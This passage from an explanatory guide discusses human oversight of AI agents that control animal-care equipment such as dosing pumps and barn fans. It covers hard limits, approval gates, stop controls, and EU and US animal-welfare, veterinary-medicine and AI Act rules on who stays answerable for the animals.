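A person still has to choose the limits. A program can enforce a 40 mL limit, but it can't determine whether 40 mL is right for these corals, or how much risk to the shrimp is acceptable to save a sick fish. The keeper should also decide on treatments that depend on a diagnosis, since most tanks have no sensor that can detect disease.

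After a cut-out stops a pump, a person should find the cause before restarting it. If the timer tripped because a relay had stuck, a reset from a phone would start the overdose again. But if the cut-out stops life support, such as an air pump, the backup should start straight away.

The keeper also has to check the assumptions behind every layer. All the limits on the reef tank are in millilitres and are set for a solution of the usual strength. If somebody refills the container with a solution twice as strong, a permitted 40 mL dose raises alkalinity by 1.1 dKH instead of 0.5. The software can't detect this until the next test, unless the person who mixed the solution enters the change.

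## What do the law and animal-care rules require of the people in charge?

Animal-welfare law requires people to inspect their animals and equipment and to prepare for breakdowns. Except for medicines, it mostly lets them decide which of an AI agent's commands need approval. The European Union is a useful example because it has separate laws on farm animals, laboratory animals and AI.

### Farm animals

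The European Union's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. Somebody must inspect animals that depend on frequent human attention, such as pigs in a closed barn, at least once a day. The same applies to any automated equipment essential to their health. A farmer who finds a defect must repair it immediately or, if that is impossible, protect the animals in some other way.

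Barns that depend on artificial ventilation also need a backup that guarantees enough fresh air if the main system fails, and an alarm that warns of a breakdown. The farmer must test the alarm regularly.

These duties cover inspection and failures, not individual commands. If an agent adjusts the fans a hundred times in a night, the farmer doesn't have to approve any of the changes, and approving them all would not count as inspecting the pigs.

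An approval gate on the backup fans could put the farmer in breach, because fans that need approval from someone who may be asleep don't guarantee enough fresh air.

The agent probably also counts as automated equipment that needs a daily inspection, so someone would have to compare its reports with the actual fan speeds and temperatures.

Farmed fish get much less protection. Keepers must take all reasonable steps to ensure their welfare, but the detailed rules on inspections, backups and alarms don't apply to fish, reptiles or amphibians. The directive therefore doesn't require an oxygen alarm on a trout farm that could run out of oxygen in 20 minutes, although national law may require one. The directive doesn't cover shrimp or other invertebrates.

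### Laboratory animals

Laboratory rules are stricter and cover fish. Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), every establishment that breeds, supplies or uses laboratory animals needs official authorization. The authorization names the person responsible for following the rules, the people who oversee the animals' welfare, and a designated veterinarian or other suitable expert.

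| Duty | Farm mammals and birds | Laboratory animals |
|---|---|---|
| Check the animals | At least daily, if they depend on frequent attention | At least daily, by a competent person |
| Check the equipment or surroundings | Inspect essential automated equipment daily | Check environmental conditions and log the temperature daily |
| Prepare for failure | Backup and alarm for artificial ventilation | Standby system for essential services, and alarms on heating and ventilation |
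| Approve each command | Not required | Not required |

An annex to *Directive 2010/63/EU* also requires laboratories to make sure their alarms keep working. An alarm like the one in New Zealand, which depended on a router without backup power, would not have met this requirement.

A laboratory may need permission before it installs an agent. It must renew its authorization after any significant change to its structure or function that could harm the animals' welfare, and giving an agent control of the ventilation could be such a change.

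The directive's closest equivalent to an approval gate applies to whole projects. Nobody may start one until a public authority has evaluated and authorized it, and staff must then follow the authorization. If an agent proposes a temperature outside the authorized range, a technician can't make the change lawful by approving it.

New rules took effect on 4 December 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024). Laboratories need contingency plans for the failure of anything essential to the animals' care. They must also test fish tanks on a set schedule, often enough to detect changes in oxygen, carbon dioxide and nitrogen compounds such as ammonia. Zebrafish, a common laboratory species, now have numerical limits, including:

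- a temperature of 24 to 29 °C;
- a pH of 6.5 to 8;
- more than 5 mg/L of dissolved oxygen;
- less than 0.1 mg/L of total ammonia.

Suppose the tank in the ten-past-two example held laboratory zebrafish. The pH would stay within the limits throughout, but the assumed 1 mg/L of total ammonia is ten times the maximum, and scheduled testing should have found it before the agent proposed anything. At the maximum of 0.1 mg/L, the same dose would raise toxic ammonia to only about 0.006 mg/L, well below the level that causes damage. But raising the pH by a full unit at once could still break the rule that laboratories must keep it as stable as possible.

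In the United States, institutions with federal health research funding must follow the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*. It calls for qualified people to care for the animals every day, including weekends and holidays, and makes an attending veterinarian responsible for the animals' health. It also advises facilities to use automatic monitoring that alerts staff to abnormal conditions and to test it regularly. Like the EU rules, it lets each facility decide how to handle routine commands.

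### Who may order a medicine

A gate may show a drug dose and a pump speed in the same kind of request, but the legal requirements differ. A keeper can decide to speed up a pump, but treatment with a prescription drug must be decided by someone with the legal authority to prescribe it, usually a vet.

Under the EU's Veterinary Medicines Regulation, a vet may write a prescription, which includes the dose, only after examining the animals or properly assessing their health in some other way. Suppose a vet prescribes 10 mL of an antibiotic a day for five days, and on the third day the agent proposes 15 mL because the fish look no better. The farmer can reject the change but has no authority to approve it. The gate should send the request to the vet and keep to the prescribed dose until the vet changes it.

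US law also allows only a licensed vet, or someone following a vet's order, to use prescription animal drugs. To use a drug in a way its label doesn't cover, the vet must know the animals from recent examinations or timely visits. A vet who knew them only from an AI agent's requests would not qualify.

Many aquarium remedies need no prescription, so the keeper's approval may be the only human decision before the drug enters the water. EU countries can also exempt some non-prescription medicines for aquarium fish from the usual marketing authorization. A careful approval gate is therefore more useful for these drugs than one might assume from the law alone.

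The farm directive also restricts substances that aren't medicines. Except for certain breeding treatments, farmers may give them only if scientific studies or established experience show that they don't harm the animals. An agent's recommendation doesn't count as either kind of evidence, even if the farmer approves it. Farmers must also record every medicinal treatment and the deaths found at each inspection, and keep the records for at least three years. A gate's log could supply the treatment records, but only if it stores what the pump actually delivered and the software company keeps it that long.

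### What the AI Act means by oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the design must allow the people in charge, as appropriate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
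- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

None of these requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

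A gate alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14. If a keeper could reject doses but couldn't stop the agent between requests, the system would lack the last item on the list. The Act also calls for built-in limits in suitable cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, describes operational constraints that the system cannot override. The 40 mL limit on the reef tank is such a constraint if the agent can't edit it.

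Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act is concerned mainly with people. A stop button that shut down every pump might leave a fish farm's workers safe while the fish suffocated. To protect the fish too, a designer has to define the safe state more broadly, for example as the agent being off and the aerators staying on.

### Is a system that controls animal housing high-risk?

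An AI system that controls an environment with living organisms usually isn't high-risk, though this is uncertain for some farm equipment. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to.

The list of sensitive uses in the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* includes biometrics, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not keeping animals. Critical infrastructure includes the water supply, but the reason given on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is the danger to people's lives and the disruption to society and the economy, so a fish farm's own pumps are unlikely to count.

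The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains two conditions for classifying AI in products as high-risk. First, the AI must be a regulated product itself or a *safety component* of one, meaning a component that is meant to protect people or property, or that could endanger them if it failed. Second, the product must require assessment by an independent body. The draft also counts products that makers may assess themselves only if they follow official standards.

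The first condition could cover equipment that keeps animals alive, because the law generally treats owned animals as property or applies property rules to them. If a ventilation controller fails and 2,000 pigs die, the farmer has lost property, and the draft counts loss of property as harm. On that reading, the controller is a safety component.

One of the draft's examples suggests the opposite. It says that AI for optimizing irrigation is not a safety component because its failure would not endanger people or property. But bad irrigation can kill a crop, which is property. If the Commission doesn't count a dead crop as damage to property, it might not count dead fish either. A footnote allows for exceptions where a failure could endanger property, so the question is still open.

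The second condition excludes many small devices whatever the answer.

| System | Could its failure endanger people or property? | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A home thermostat that learns a family's habits | Usually not, since the result is discomfort or a higher bill | No |
| A Wi-Fi dosing pump with built-in AI | Perhaps, if dead fish count | No, if its maker may assess its safety without an outside body |
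| AI built into a barn's ventilation machinery | Perhaps, and more clearly if gas could harm workers | Only if the machinery rules require outside assessment |
| An agent that a keeper connects to ordinary pumps | Perhaps | No, unless the agent is itself a regulated product or part of one |

Under the draft, a thermostat is a safety component if its failure could endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended and even if the sales material uses the word "comfort". The draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a job into small steps.

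### Machinery and the new dates

EU machinery rules probably cover motor-driven feeders and barn vents. They are meant to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property, so they mention animals more directly than the AI Act's definition of a safety component. They apply mainly to companies that make and sell machines, and a farmer who buys one still has duties under the farm directive.

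The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, means that high-risk AI in machinery will no longer fall directly under Article 14 of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also postponed the AI Act's own requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent might well count as a significant change, so a maker that updates its model every few months could lose the exemption.

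### Pets and home aquariums

These laws don't regulate how people keep home aquariums. The farm directive covers animals kept for farming, the laboratory directive covers animals kept for science, and the AI Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. In the EU, protection for a home aquarium comes mostly from national law.

England and Wales have a broader rule, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which requires anyone responsible for a pet, including pet fish, to take reasonable steps to meet its needs. The Act doesn't specify how often to test the water or whether a dosing pump needs a limit. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to leave an agent in charge for a weekend. The Act doesn't protect the corals in the reef tank because they are invertebrates.

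The main US federal law, also called the Animal Welfare Act, doesn't cover fish and excludes animals farmed for food. State cruelty laws may apply, but they mostly deal with harm after it has happened. A hobbyist in either country can connect an agent to a dosing pump without needing anyone's approval.

### A person remains answerable

The farm directive places its duties on the owner or keeper, meaning the person or company in charge of the animals. An AI agent is neither, so it can't take over those duties. If a faulty agent kills the animals, its maker may share the liability, but the keeper still had a duty to inspect the barn and provide a working backup.

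If a pig farmer spends Saturday at a wedding and approves twelve requests by phone, somebody competent still has to walk through the barn that day and check the animals, the fans and the agent, because approving requests doesn't count as inspecting the pigs. The farm should write down who that person is for every day and night, and make sure they have the keys, the vet's number and the authority to switch the agent off.

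The gate's log may become evidence of what the approver knew. If the fish die after a dose, the log might show that the keeper approved the dose one minute after reading that nobody had tested the ammonia for six days.
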